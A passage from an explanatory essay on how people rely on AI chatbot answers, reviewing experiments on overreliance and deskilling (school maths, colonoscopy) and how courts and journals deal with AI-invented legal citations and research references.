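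People were somewhat more careful when money was at stake. They asked the AI for advice on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4 in Study 2, and on 4.5 instead of 5.3 in Study 3. With AI available, they also gave more right answers in all three studies. But because of the penalty, answering paid only for someone who was more than 50% sure, so people should have said "I don't know" much more often than they did. Over the six questions, people without AI lost between 3 and 7 cents on average and people with AI lost between 36 and 39 cents, so both groups would have done better to answer nothing.

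Marcoccia and colleagues predicted before collecting the data that money would make people say "I don't know" more often, but less so when AI was available. This interaction didn't appear in any of the three studies. In Study 3, for example, money raised the rate of such answers by 9 percentage points without AI and 6 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. In relative terms, money had a larger effect with AI, where it more than quadrupled a very low rate.

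They suggest that an available answer lowers the threshold at which people think they know enough to respond. But the confidence ratings allow a simpler explanation, which is that people may have just believed the AI and kept the same threshold. In Study 2, people with AI and money at stake were 74% confident on average, and anyone who is 74% sure should answer when the threshold is 50%. To separate these explanations, researchers could compare equally confident people with and without AI, and see whether those with AI still say "I don't know" less often.

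### Whether people could have known

Marcoccia and colleagues picked questions the AI would get wrong, so that nobody could explain the result as sensible reliance on a good tool. But relying on an answer can be sensible even when it turns out to be wrong, as with Carla's train times. The participants didn't know how the questions had been picked or which model they were using, and they didn't find out after each question whether the advice had been right.

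Many participants had probably used better models. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in July 2026, they often answered correctly, though none correctly named the car that a character drives in an Italian comedy. A person who has seen chatbots get such questions right, and can't remember the film, has good reason to prefer the chatbot's answer to a guess. Participants may also have assumed that university researchers wouldn't give them an assistant that was nearly always wrong.

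There are two replies to this. First, people gave up right answers as well as guesses. If they remembered the uniform, they had evidence against the AI, though we don't know how well they remembered it, and people without AI were only 30% confident on average. Second, people with money at stake did better with the same advice, so some of them must have had a way to improve on it. That could have been their own memory or a quick web search, which the experiments didn't record.

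There was also no comparison with a human adviser. According to Marcoccia and colleagues, people usually give other people's advice too little weight, moving only about a third of the way towards it. But people with no answer of their own have nothing to move away from, so a stranger's confident answer might have made "I don't know" almost as rare as the AI's did.

Shaw and Nave's puzzles provide stronger evidence of overreliance. Their participants also had no particular reason to distrust the chatbot, but they could check its answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle by adding two numbers.

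### When people can look things up

Outside experiments, people who doubt a chatbot can check its answer in another tab. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) let 199 people do this while a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Participants answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. Each question appeared with a chatbot's answer, and three of the six answers were right. Half of the participants had a neutral chatbot, and the rest had a warm one that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis.

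Whether people checked depended mostly on habit. Eighty-two people visited websites other than AI tools on all six questions and 63 never did, so neither group adjusted its checking to how doubtful each answer was. Whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference to whether people checked. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere and more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions.

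The number of ordinary websites people visited didn't predict their accuracy either. This isn't very surprising, because Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which sources conflict, so a search has only a modest chance of exposing the error. For instance, a 2001 study found self-recognition in dolphins, but many websites name elephants as the first because of a better-known 2006 study. One answer that Yazan and colleagues counted as wrong, that a country first recognised internet access as a human right in 2000, is defensible on a looser reading of the question.

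People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, and Yazan and colleagues recommend using such tools to check AI answers. The evidence for this is weak, because people were no more accurate on the questions where they consulted more AI pages than usual. Those who tended to consult other tools may have been more accurate for other reasons.

Warmth had a smaller effect than the paper's emphasis suggests. When the chatbot was wrong, warmth about doubled the odds that people agreed with it but didn't significantly reduce their accuracy. The questions had four options, so some people who agreed with the warm chatbot might otherwise have picked a different wrong answer. The estimated effect on agreement was almost as large when the chatbot was right, though it narrowly missed statistical significance. Warmth may therefore make people agree more in general, which would help them when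 the chatbot is right.

Some people trusted the chatbot too little. Those who thought a question was too hard for it rejected more of its wrong answers but also more of its right ones, and were slightly less accurate overall. People who knew terms such as "token" and "hallucination" did better when the chatbot was wrong and not clearly worse when it was right.

### What people do on the screen

All these experiments judge people by their final answers. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pauses of 77 people while they worked with a chatbot. Each participant ranked items by their usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarised a science article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers instructed the chatbot to make plausible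 mistakes and to defend them if anyone objected. They then used software to group similar stretches of behaviour, and looked for groups in which people had accepted unusually many or few of the mistakes.

People who accepted few mistakes tended to read the task carefully before using the chatbot and to edit what they pasted. In the ranking task, they read the chatbot's advice once and then ranked the items themselves. People who accepted many mistakes went back to the chatbot for each item. In the trip-planning task, they copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, while those who accepted few mistakes did so one to three times a minute.

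These are correlations, and some are nearly true by definition, since anyone who pastes a paragraph containing three mistakes and doesn't edit it has kept all three. The researchers also gave participants 15 minutes for each task and designed the tasks to be hard to finish in that time without the chatbot.

The most interesting pattern came from nine people in the ranking task who paused, typed and deleted, and questioned the chatbot, but then accepted its answer anyway. One of them had pointed out that there is no air on the moon. One participant wrote that they had discussed their disagreement with the chatbot and "it convinced me". These people resemble Hugo, not Iris. They noticed that something was wrong and asked about it, but asking the source they doubted was not an independent check. By Shaw and Nave's method they would count as having surrendered, although they had scrutinised the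 answer more than most.

### What a laboratory can't reproduce

In most of these experiments, even a careful person had little reason to check the AI's answer. In Shaw and Nave's first two studies, a wrong answer carried no penalty. In Marcoccia and colleagues' studies, replacing a wrong answer with a right one earned participants at most 20 cents. A minute is worth the same 20 cents to someone who values their time at $12 an hour, so a one-minute search wouldn't have left them better off even if they had been certain that the AI was wrong. We can therefore learn little about how someone would treat a doubtful answer about a drug dose from seeing them accept one about a cartoon turtle.

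Real stakes don't necessarily make people more careful. People at work may have more to lose than people in a laboratory study, but they also have deadlines and many more answers to read. Errors are also rarer at work, so people have fewer chances to become suspicious. People outside the laboratory might therefore accept a larger share of the wrong answers they see, but suffer less harm overall because they see fewer of them.

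Who the chatbot speaks for may also matter. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research relevant to chatbots that speak for an organisation, such as an airline or a hospital. Customers can reasonably take such a chatbot's answer as the organisation's own. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. A customer who believes such an answer has better grounds than someone who believes an anonymous chatbot. Few studies examine how people use these systems in practice.

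Blanchard and colleagues separate three things that studies often treat as one: whether people doubt an answer, whether they check it, and whether they act on it. Erin and Finn both acted on the wrong train times, but only Erin doubted them. Blanchard and colleagues classify all 18 studies they compare as measuring whether people acted on the AI's answer, but only six as measuring checking and two as measuring doubt. They also want researchers to record whether a check succeeded, since people can look for a mistake and fail to find it.

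An experiment that shows people a finished AI answer leaves out the conversation that produces it. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which 1,298 members of the public used AI models to work out what was wrong in ten medical scenarios. On their own, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using the models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used their usual sources.

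## Whether using AI weakens critical judgement

Someone who accepts a wrong answer from a chatbot may still be able to reject that answer when not using the chatbot. Shaw and Nave's participants scored lower on puzzles when the AI misled them, but that doesn't show whether they would do worse on new puzzles a week later. If regular use weakens people's judgement, the harm extends well beyond the wrong answers they accept from AI.

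### What there is to lose

*Critical judgement* is the skill and willingness to assess a claim, including deciding whether it needs checking. It has at least four parts, which can weaken separately. Suppose Kira, a bookkeeper, asks a chatbot whether a client can deduct the full price of a van this year, and it wrongly answers yes.

| Part | How it could save Kira from the mistake | How to measure it |
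|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | She remembers that the deduction has a limit | A test of the subject, without AI |
| Reasoning skill | She notices that two steps of the answer contradict each other | New problems that need no special knowledge |
| Habit of checking | She looks up the rule although the answer sounds right | A record of what she looks up |
| Knowing when she doesn't know | She realises that she has never dealt with a van | A comparison of her confidence with her accuracy |

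The claim that AI weakens judgement may mean that people think less while they use it. Testing this requires measuring effort or attention during the task. The claim may also mean that people do worse afterwards without AI. Testing that requires taking the AI away and comparing them with similar people who never had it. Or it may mean that the loss lasts, in which case people have to be tested again weeks or months later.

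Losing a skill is also different from never learning it. A student who copies every homework answer doesn't forget any algebra but ends up knowing less of it than classmates who did the work.

### Bainbridge's argument about practice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the classic account of how automation weakens skill. It describes people who monitor industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which usually means monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails. But manual skill fades without use, and rarely used knowledge is harder to recall. Because operators take over when something has already gone wrong, they need more skill than usual despite having had less practice than before.

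Suppose Kira used to process 1,000 invoices a year, 20 of them odd. If software now handles the 980 ordinary ones, she has lost 98% of her practice and is left with only the hard cases. If the software doesn't flag the odd ones, she also has to find them, which is difficult because even highly motivated people can't watch for a rare event for more than about half an hour.

Bainbridge also noted a concern that the first people to monitor an automated plant rely on skills they learned by running it by hand, which their successors will never have. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in. She suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. At one plant she knew of, operators switched to manual control at night unless a manager was there to stop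 them.

Chatbots fit this account only partly. Users can do the task without the chatbot at any time, and those who check its answers still practise some skill. Whether people do either is an empirical question.

### Thinking less while using AI

Most people who use AI at work say it saves them mental effort. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Participants described 936 tasks and said they had thought critically in 59% of them. For each task, they also compared how much effort six mental activities took with and without AI. They reported less effort for understanding and organising information in 79% of cases, and for evaluating it in 55%. In 16% of cases, they said evaluation took more effort, often because they had to check what the AI had written.

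People were less likely to report thinking critically when they were more confident in the AI, with the odds falling by about half for each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale. People who were more confident in their own ability reported more critical thinking. In their comments on why they didn't think critically, 83 people mentioned trusting or relying on the AI, 58 mentioned trouble inspecting its answers, and 44 mentioned a lack of time. One sales representative, who had to meet a daily quota or risk losing the job, used AI to save time and had little time left to think about the results.

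All of this is self-reported, and Lee and colleagues noticed that some participants mistook less effort for less critical thinking. The survey also can't show what caused what. Perhaps confidence in AI makes people careless, or perhaps people are confident about easy tasks, which need little thought. Fifty-five people said they hadn't thought critically because the task was trivial, and by the rule that a check should be worth the effort, many of them were probably right not to.

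*PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool for reflecting on one's own AI use, describes another survey, of 666 people. Those who used AI more scored lower on critical thinking, especially if they were young. Here too, the causation could be reversed, since people who dislike hard thinking have more reason to use AI.

Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab looked for more direct evidence by recording the electrical activity of 54 people's brains as they wrote essays. Participants used ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools (*Learning by Chatting?*, 2026). *PAUSE* reports that the ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written. Some effects lingered when they later wrote without help, which Kosmyna and colleagues called "cognitive debt".

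The study supports the claim that people think less when ChatGPT writes for them. That is unsurprising, as is their poor recall of text they didn't compose. Lingering effects would matter more, but the study split only 54 people into three groups of about 18, and weaker brain connectivity isn't the same as worse judgement. Confirming such effects would take a larger study that tests how well people reason afterwards.

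### Doing worse when the AI is gone

Randomised experiments give better evidence on what happens when people lose access to AI. The best known, reported in Bastani and colleagues' *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, took place in Turkish high schools, during maths practice sessions that covered about 15% of the curriculum in each of three grades. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, nearly 1,000 students practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, a tutor version that gave hints instead of answers, or only their textbooks and other usual resources.

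The ordinary chatbot raised students' practice scores by 48%, and the tutor version raised them by 127%. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had a chatbot, which is like scoring about 50 out of 100 instead of 60. The tutor version removed most of this harm, but its gain in practice didn't lead to a similar gain in the exam.

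Most students with the ordinary chatbot simply asked it for the answer. The chatbot was right only 51% of the time, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, so some of the harm may have come from copying wrong solutions. The tutor also included material from teachers, so its better result doesn't show that withholding answers helped.

A newer experiment avoided the problem of wrong answers by putting the correct solutions in the AI's instructions. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave American adults a series of fraction problems, and some had GPT-5 in a sidebar. After 11 or 12 problems, the researchers removed the AI without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone.

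| Last three problems | Had AI earlier | Never had AI |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: solved | 57% | 74% |
| Experiment 1: skipped | 20% | 11% |
| Experiment 2: solved | 71% | 77% |
| Experiment 2: skipped | 10% | 7% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. The researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass this test by copying, so the rule probably removed many weak participants from the group without AI but not from the other. The second experiment, with 585 people in the final analysis, used a short test before anyone had AI, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping could be due to chance. A third experiment tested reading comprehension.

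In Experiment 2, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the last problems, those who had asked for hints solved 76%, and those who never had the AI solved 77%. People who had the AI but ignored it solved 89%. Ignoring an AI is very unlikely to make anyone better at fractions, so these groups must have differed in other ways, such as skill or determination, and their scores don't show that hints are harmless. All the groups did about equally well on the first test, but its problems were easy and may not have revealed such differences.

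The 6-point gap is still good evidence that people can do worse straight after using AI, even when the AI is always right. But it needn't mean that using AI harmed their ability. The people without AI had more practice, because they had just worked through 11 problems and seen the correct solution to any they got wrong. The others may also have been annoyed at losing the AI, and nobody was paid more for right answers.

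Practice probably mattered in a study of logic puzzles too. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't. They had chosen whether to ask, so the weaker ones may have needed more help. The more useful finding is that people did better with AI than they later did without it, so anyone who judges their own ability by what they produce with AI will tend to overestimate it.

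Other experiments found no harm, or found that AI taught people something. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Karny and colleagues in which AI helped people while they used it but had no detectable effect on them afterwards. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people worked on four areas of maths. Those who received help written by ChatGPT had learning gains of 17%, while those without help gained 1.85%, too little to count as a real improvement. Help written by human tutors did no better than ChatGPT's.

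These results are compatible with the Turkish one because the help served a different purpose. A worked solution can teach a student who is trying to learn the method, but it can also let a student get the answer without learning it. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites an OECD review in which several studies found that people did better with AI, but once they lost access they had no advantage and were sometimes worse off.

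### Whether the loss lasts

The best evidence of a lasting effect in schools and universities concerns material students never learned. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Barcaui, in which undergraduates who had used AI in their coursework still performed worse later. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analysed millions of answers on a commercial maths platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. It compared problems AI can easily solve with ones it can't, and supervised work with unsupervised work. Students spent less time on the problems AI could solve and learned less from them.

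Nobody assigned these students to use AI, so another change at the same time may explain the effect, though it would have had to affect mainly the problems that AI can solve. The effect continued for almost three years, but students also kept using AI, so the study doesn't show that anyone would stay behind after going back to doing the problems alone.

Evidence that experts lose skills they already have comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres for three months before and three months after AI arrived. Once the centres had the AI, they switched it on or off depending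 on the date. The share of examinations without AI that found an adenoma fell from 28.4% before its arrival to 22.4% after.

Lack of practice is an unlikely explanation. The doctors had worked for almost 28 years on average, and they still did 648 unaided examinations in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, doubts that they could have lost a skill in three months and suggests that their habits may have changed instead. For example, doctors used to seeing marks on the screen might search it less actively when the marks are missing.

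The AI may also not be the cause. The number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from the waiting list. Busier doctors may search less thoroughly, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that other differences probably remained and that the study doesn't report how long the doctors spent looking.

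In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through more than 5,000 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. In the table, the Polish figures count adenomas of any size and the Norwegian ones count polyps of at least 5 mm, so only the changes within a row are meaningful.

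| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, while using it on other days | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | – |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | – | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | – | 36.3% |

In Norway, neither group was detectably worse after losing the AI than before getting it. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error runs from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 2, so a modest loss remains possible. The less experienced doctors had 17 more months of experience by the end, which could have hidden a loss. Three of those seven doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

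Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors were affected because they were still using AI on other days, and that the effect fades once the AI is gone. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline. This makes a permanent loss of skill look less likely than a temporary change in how doctors search. *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez's 2026 review of AI in diagnosis, finds that the evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting such effects are. A temporary change can still harm patients if the AI breaks down during a working week.

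None of this resolves Bainbridge's worry about the next generation. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* combined five randomised trials and found that trainees and less experienced doctors detected more adenomas with AI. It names their later performance without AI as the priority for research. Even the less experienced doctors in Norway had done at least 100 colonoscopies before they joined the study, so they had learned the basics without AI.

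Working with fractions and detecting polyps are also narrow skills. Much less research follows people's habit of checking, or their sense of what they don't know, over months of AI use. The closest study, *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, had people assess claims with AI's help over several weeks. The help made them more accurate at the time, but they didn't become detectably better at judging claims before they turned to the AI. Their accuracy on new claims right after using it declined from week to week. That is worrying, but a lasting loss should also appear at the start of a session, before people have used the AI that day, and the reported decline was in their accuracy afterwards.

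### What calculators and maps suggest

People have handed mental work to tools before, with mixed results. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' arithmetic and problem-solving. It also cites research in which people who habitually used satellite navigation had worse spatial memory, which declined faster over three years. Another study linked technology use to a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment, though people in good cognitive health may also find technology easier to use.

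The calculator studies are reassuring, but they took place in classrooms, where students presumably also learned how arithmetic works. Calculators also almost never get a sum wrong, so their users mainly need to catch their own typing errors. Someone who means to multiply 48 by 52 but types 520 instead of 52 will get 24,960. They can notice the mistake without doing long multiplication if they know that 50 times 50 is 2,500. Losing the ability to estimate therefore harms checking much more than losing long multiplication does.

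A driver who relies on satnav and has forgotten the way across town can usually manage, because road signs provide an independent check and a wrong turn soon becomes obvious. Knowing the route matters when the signal fails or the map is out of date. Losing a skill is therefore safer when the tool rarely fails, its failures are easy to notice, and another source can replace the tool.

Chatbots often fail the second condition, since their wrong answers read like their right ones. Chatbots also do a much wider range of work than calculators, including the reasoning that people would use to check them. Some of the skills they replace, such as formatting references, remembering a programming language's commands or finding an elegant phrase, matter little for checking. Composing an argument is a less clear case, because people often find gaps in their reasoning by trying to write it down.

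Domain knowledge is the hardest part of critical judgement to replace entirely. Kira can safely forget the exact limit on the van deduction, because she can look it up in a minute. But if she forgets that there is a limit at all, the chatbot's answer will look complete and she will have no reason to look anything up.

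## How courts, journals and workplaces check written work

When a writer misses a mistake, a colleague, an editor or a judge may still catch it. But no court, journal or company has enough people to check everything, so most rely on a mixture of sampling, signatures and the effort that writing takes.

An auditor may open a sample of 50 of a company's 5,000 invoices and judge the rest by what she finds. A signature makes someone responsible for a text. A lawyer who signs a brief that misleads the court risks a fine or even the loss of their licence, so judges have usually been able to assume that the cases in a brief exist. The effort of writing a paper reduces the number of bad ones a journal has to read, because few people will spend months on a paper they expect it to reject.

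The effort filter mostly fails when polished text takes little effort to produce, for the same reason that proposals on Freelancer.com stopped showing who had worked on them. Signatures still work better, as long as the signer has something to lose and somebody notices the errors. How well sampling works depends on how the errors are spread. If half of a paper's 40 references are invented, an editor who looks up five at random has a 98% chance of finding at least one invented reference, but if only one is invented, the chance is 12.5%.

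### How an invented case reaches a judge

Courts in Britain and America decide cases partly by following earlier decisions, so lawyers cite those decisions to support their arguments. Language models easily get citations wrong, because the names, years and page numbers follow no pattern.

*AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's online database of court decisions about AI hallucinations, describes the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, in detail. In 2023, two lawyers in New York were opposing an airline's request to dismiss a passenger's injury claim. Their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases, so they used ChatGPT. It made up at least six decisions, with quotations and citations to other cases, and the lawyers included them in their filing.

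The two lawyers could have caught the error by looking up the cases. After the airline's lawyers tried to find the cases and the court asked about them, the two stood by them and submitted apparent copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented decision. He punished them for the original mistake, for failing as gatekeepers and for refusing to admit that failure.

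Out-of-state lawyers often work with a local lawyer who knows the court and can file there, so a second lawyer sometimes handles a brief before the court sees it. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which the local lawyer said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its invented citations. The judge found that all three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct, but penalised only the other two, with sanctions of $3,000. The local lawyer's involvement gave the court reason to think that someone else vouched for the brief, though he'd had little time to read it.

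The opposing side has the best motive to check citations, because it benefits from exposing an invented case. But checking isn't always easy, because many American decisions are "unpublished" and lawyers often cite them by their number in a commercial database. A tenant facing a landlord's lawyer is unlikely to have a subscription. PracticeSource's *Two Solutions for Hallucinated Citations to Unpublished Cases* points out that someone without one will struggle to read such a case or even to be sure that it exists.

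If the opponent misses the error, only the judge and the judge's staff can still catch it, and they can introduce errors of their own. By October 2025, the database attributed two of its 324 American cases to judges, according to Cronkite News (2025). An invented case in a ruling is more dangerous than one in a brief, because other lawyers can cite the ruling.

A person can pick up a made-up case from AI without choosing to use a chatbot. In November 2026, the Guardian reported that a senior British prosecutor had cited one to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the case came from an AI answer to an ordinary internet search, according to the Cedar Lounge Revolution's *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a blog post that quotes the report.

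### Real cases that don't support the argument

Anyone with access to the right database can check in a minute whether a case exists, but checking whether it supports the argument takes much longer. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), a paper about automating the second check, notes that two passages can discuss the same legal doctrine and still support different conclusions. A reader who skims the cited page will see the right subject and may not check further.

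*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees. The defendants told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained invented quotations and invented claims about the law. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted revising the brief with AI without verifying the citations, and filed a correction. The correction removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases, so the defendants had to write to the court again.

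This lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. Brinsa also reports that the firm had a policy on AI and had trained more than 200 employees. The court spared the firm but ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 himself. He almost certainly knew that AI invents things, but even after the warning he failed to open the cases and compare them with his text.

AI can invent the facts of a case as well as the law. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports a case in which ChatGPT invented police testimony. Checking that testimony required reading the trial record, since a legal database would not have helped.

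### Whether fines make checking pay

Penalties have grown since *Mata*. A federal judge in New York ended one case as a punishment and ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations (Law360, *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). Another judge barred a California lawyer from a Massachusetts case and made him pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs (Law360, *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*). A Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings, fined him and referred him to the state Bar, which can discipline lawyers (Law360, *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*).

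The size matters, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a brief cites 20 cases and each takes five minutes to look up. At $300 an hour, the check costs $500. Suppose also that 5% of unchecked briefs contain an invented case, and that courts catch half of these. With a $5,000 fine, a lawyer who never checks loses an average of

0.05 × 0.5 × $5,000 = $125

per brief, so the fine alone doesn't make checking worthwhile. A bill for $39,000 raises the average loss to $975, and then it does. These numbers are made up, and they leave out the lawyer's reputation and the harm to the client. But they show why it makes sense to charge the lawyer for the other side's time. Otherwise the lawyer saves $500 by not checking, and the opponent has to do the work.

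Courts are inconsistent in catching and punishing errors, though doubling the share they catch and punish would have the same effect as doubling the fine. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes one court that found errors in a government filing and only issued a warning. In another case, a dissenting appeals judge complained of "an astonishing number" of wrong and hallucinated citations in a brief.

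Litigants who represent themselves have no law licence to lose. In an early Australian case in Charlotin's database, the court dismissed an appeal that cited fictitious authorities but imposed no penalty, because the man was representing himself. In Maine, a court dismissed a self-represented litigant's complaint and made them pay the other side's legal fees. The threat of such penalties works best on professionals who appear in court regularly, because courts mostly punish self-represented litigants after the fact, and many of them will never file anything again.

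Courts have also written new rules. One American state now requires filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", as UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes. Lawyers already vouch for the briefs they sign, so for them the rule is mainly a reminder. It may matter more to people filing for the first time.

Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, observes that such filings have persisted despite court orders about AI, ethics opinions and training courses. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who promised not to cite nonexistent cases again, then cited more in the next sentence.

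In *A Typology of Typos*, a 2026 article whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026), Benjamin Sobel, Brandon Liu and Sunoo Park argue that hallucinations don't differ in form from other citation errors, so courts should ignore where an error came from. Some judges instead want stricter treatment for errors that come from AI. The article's position seems right, and courts lose little by adopting it. A lawyer who cites a case that doesn't exist can't have read it, while one who gets a page number wrong probably has read the case, and a judge can punish the fake citation without finding out which program wrote it.

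### What the number of known cases shows

Damien Charlotin, a legal scholar in Paris, had found 2,334 cases involving hallucinated material by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). He started his database to find out whether hallucinations were a real problem, and he doesn't think this is very many.

The count can't show the rate of invented citations, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants wrote with AI in the same period. It leaves out errors that nobody noticed and errors that a judge noticed but didn't write about, and it includes some decisions in which AI use was only alleged. Coverage is best in the United States, where court records are easiest to get, so the count is weak evidence of which countries have the most trouble.

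The trend in Charlotin's counts is just as hard to interpret. He logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first eight weeks of the fourth. He attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools. He may be right, but judges may also have stopped writing about a mistake that no longer surprises them, or lawyers may now be misdescribing real cases, which is harder to spot. Counts for recent quarters also tend to rise as Charlotin finds more decisions. In the spring he told Scientific American that he was seeing about 350 to 400 cases a quarter, fewer than he now lists for either of the first two quarters.

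Most of the cases come from people representing themselves, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). Matthew Lee, an English barrister, finds the same in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), which collects confirmed and suspected British incidents. In it, 64% of the entries involve litigants without a lawyer, 18% involve lawyers, and the rest are mixed or unclear. Lee warns that these shares don't show who makes more mistakes. Nobody has counted how many filings each group produces with AI, and judges may well look harder at a brief from somebody with no legal training.

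Sobel, Liu and Park tried to measure the rate of defective citations in millions of court filings from 2015 to 2025. The rate was about 6% every year, with no spike, so lawyers were already filing defective citations before ChatGPT.

It doesn't show that AI has done no harm, though. If one citation in 500 were now an AI invention, the total would rise from 6% to only 6.2%, and a change that small could easily go unnoticed. Sobel and colleagues stress how hard it is to tell hallucinations from human errors on this scale. Invented cases also cause readers more trouble, because a reader can usually still track down a case cited with the wrong year but can't find one that never existed. Legal Theory Blog's abstract implies the first point when it notes that imperfect citations often work in practice.

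### Invented references in research

The estimate of how often citations are invented is better for research papers than for court filings. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers against large databases of published work. Some references had always failed to match because of misprints or gaps in the databases, so the researchers measured how often this happened before language models came into wide use and counted only the excess since then as invented.

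| Where the papers appeared | Estimated share of references invented, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv (preprints, mostly in physics, mathematics and computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (preprints in biology) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (working papers in social science and law) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (journal articles, mostly in medicine and biology) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

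A preprint is a paper posted before any journal has reviewed it. The estimate for all of 2025 is 146,932 invented references, assuming the trend up to August continued. The true number may be higher, because the method detects only invented titles. The increase was largest in the fields and papers whose wording showed the most signs of a language model, which suggests that AI caused it, though something else could in principle have done so.

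Few authors submitted papers full of invented references. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references failed to match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half failed rose by only 0.1. An editor who looks up five references out of 40 can easily miss the few that are invented.

Neither arXiv moderators nor journal editors and peer reviewers stopped most invented references. Manuscripts that arXiv moderators rejected contained invented references at 4.5 times the rate of accepted ones. Even so, Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the invented references got past the moderators, whose job isn't to audit reference lists. The team also followed 2,241 biology preprints into journals and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions.

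Specialists in language models do no better. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found invented references in nearly 300 papers from six leading conferences on language processing, and most of those papers had been accepted. It suggests that reviewers have too many papers and too little time to verify citations.

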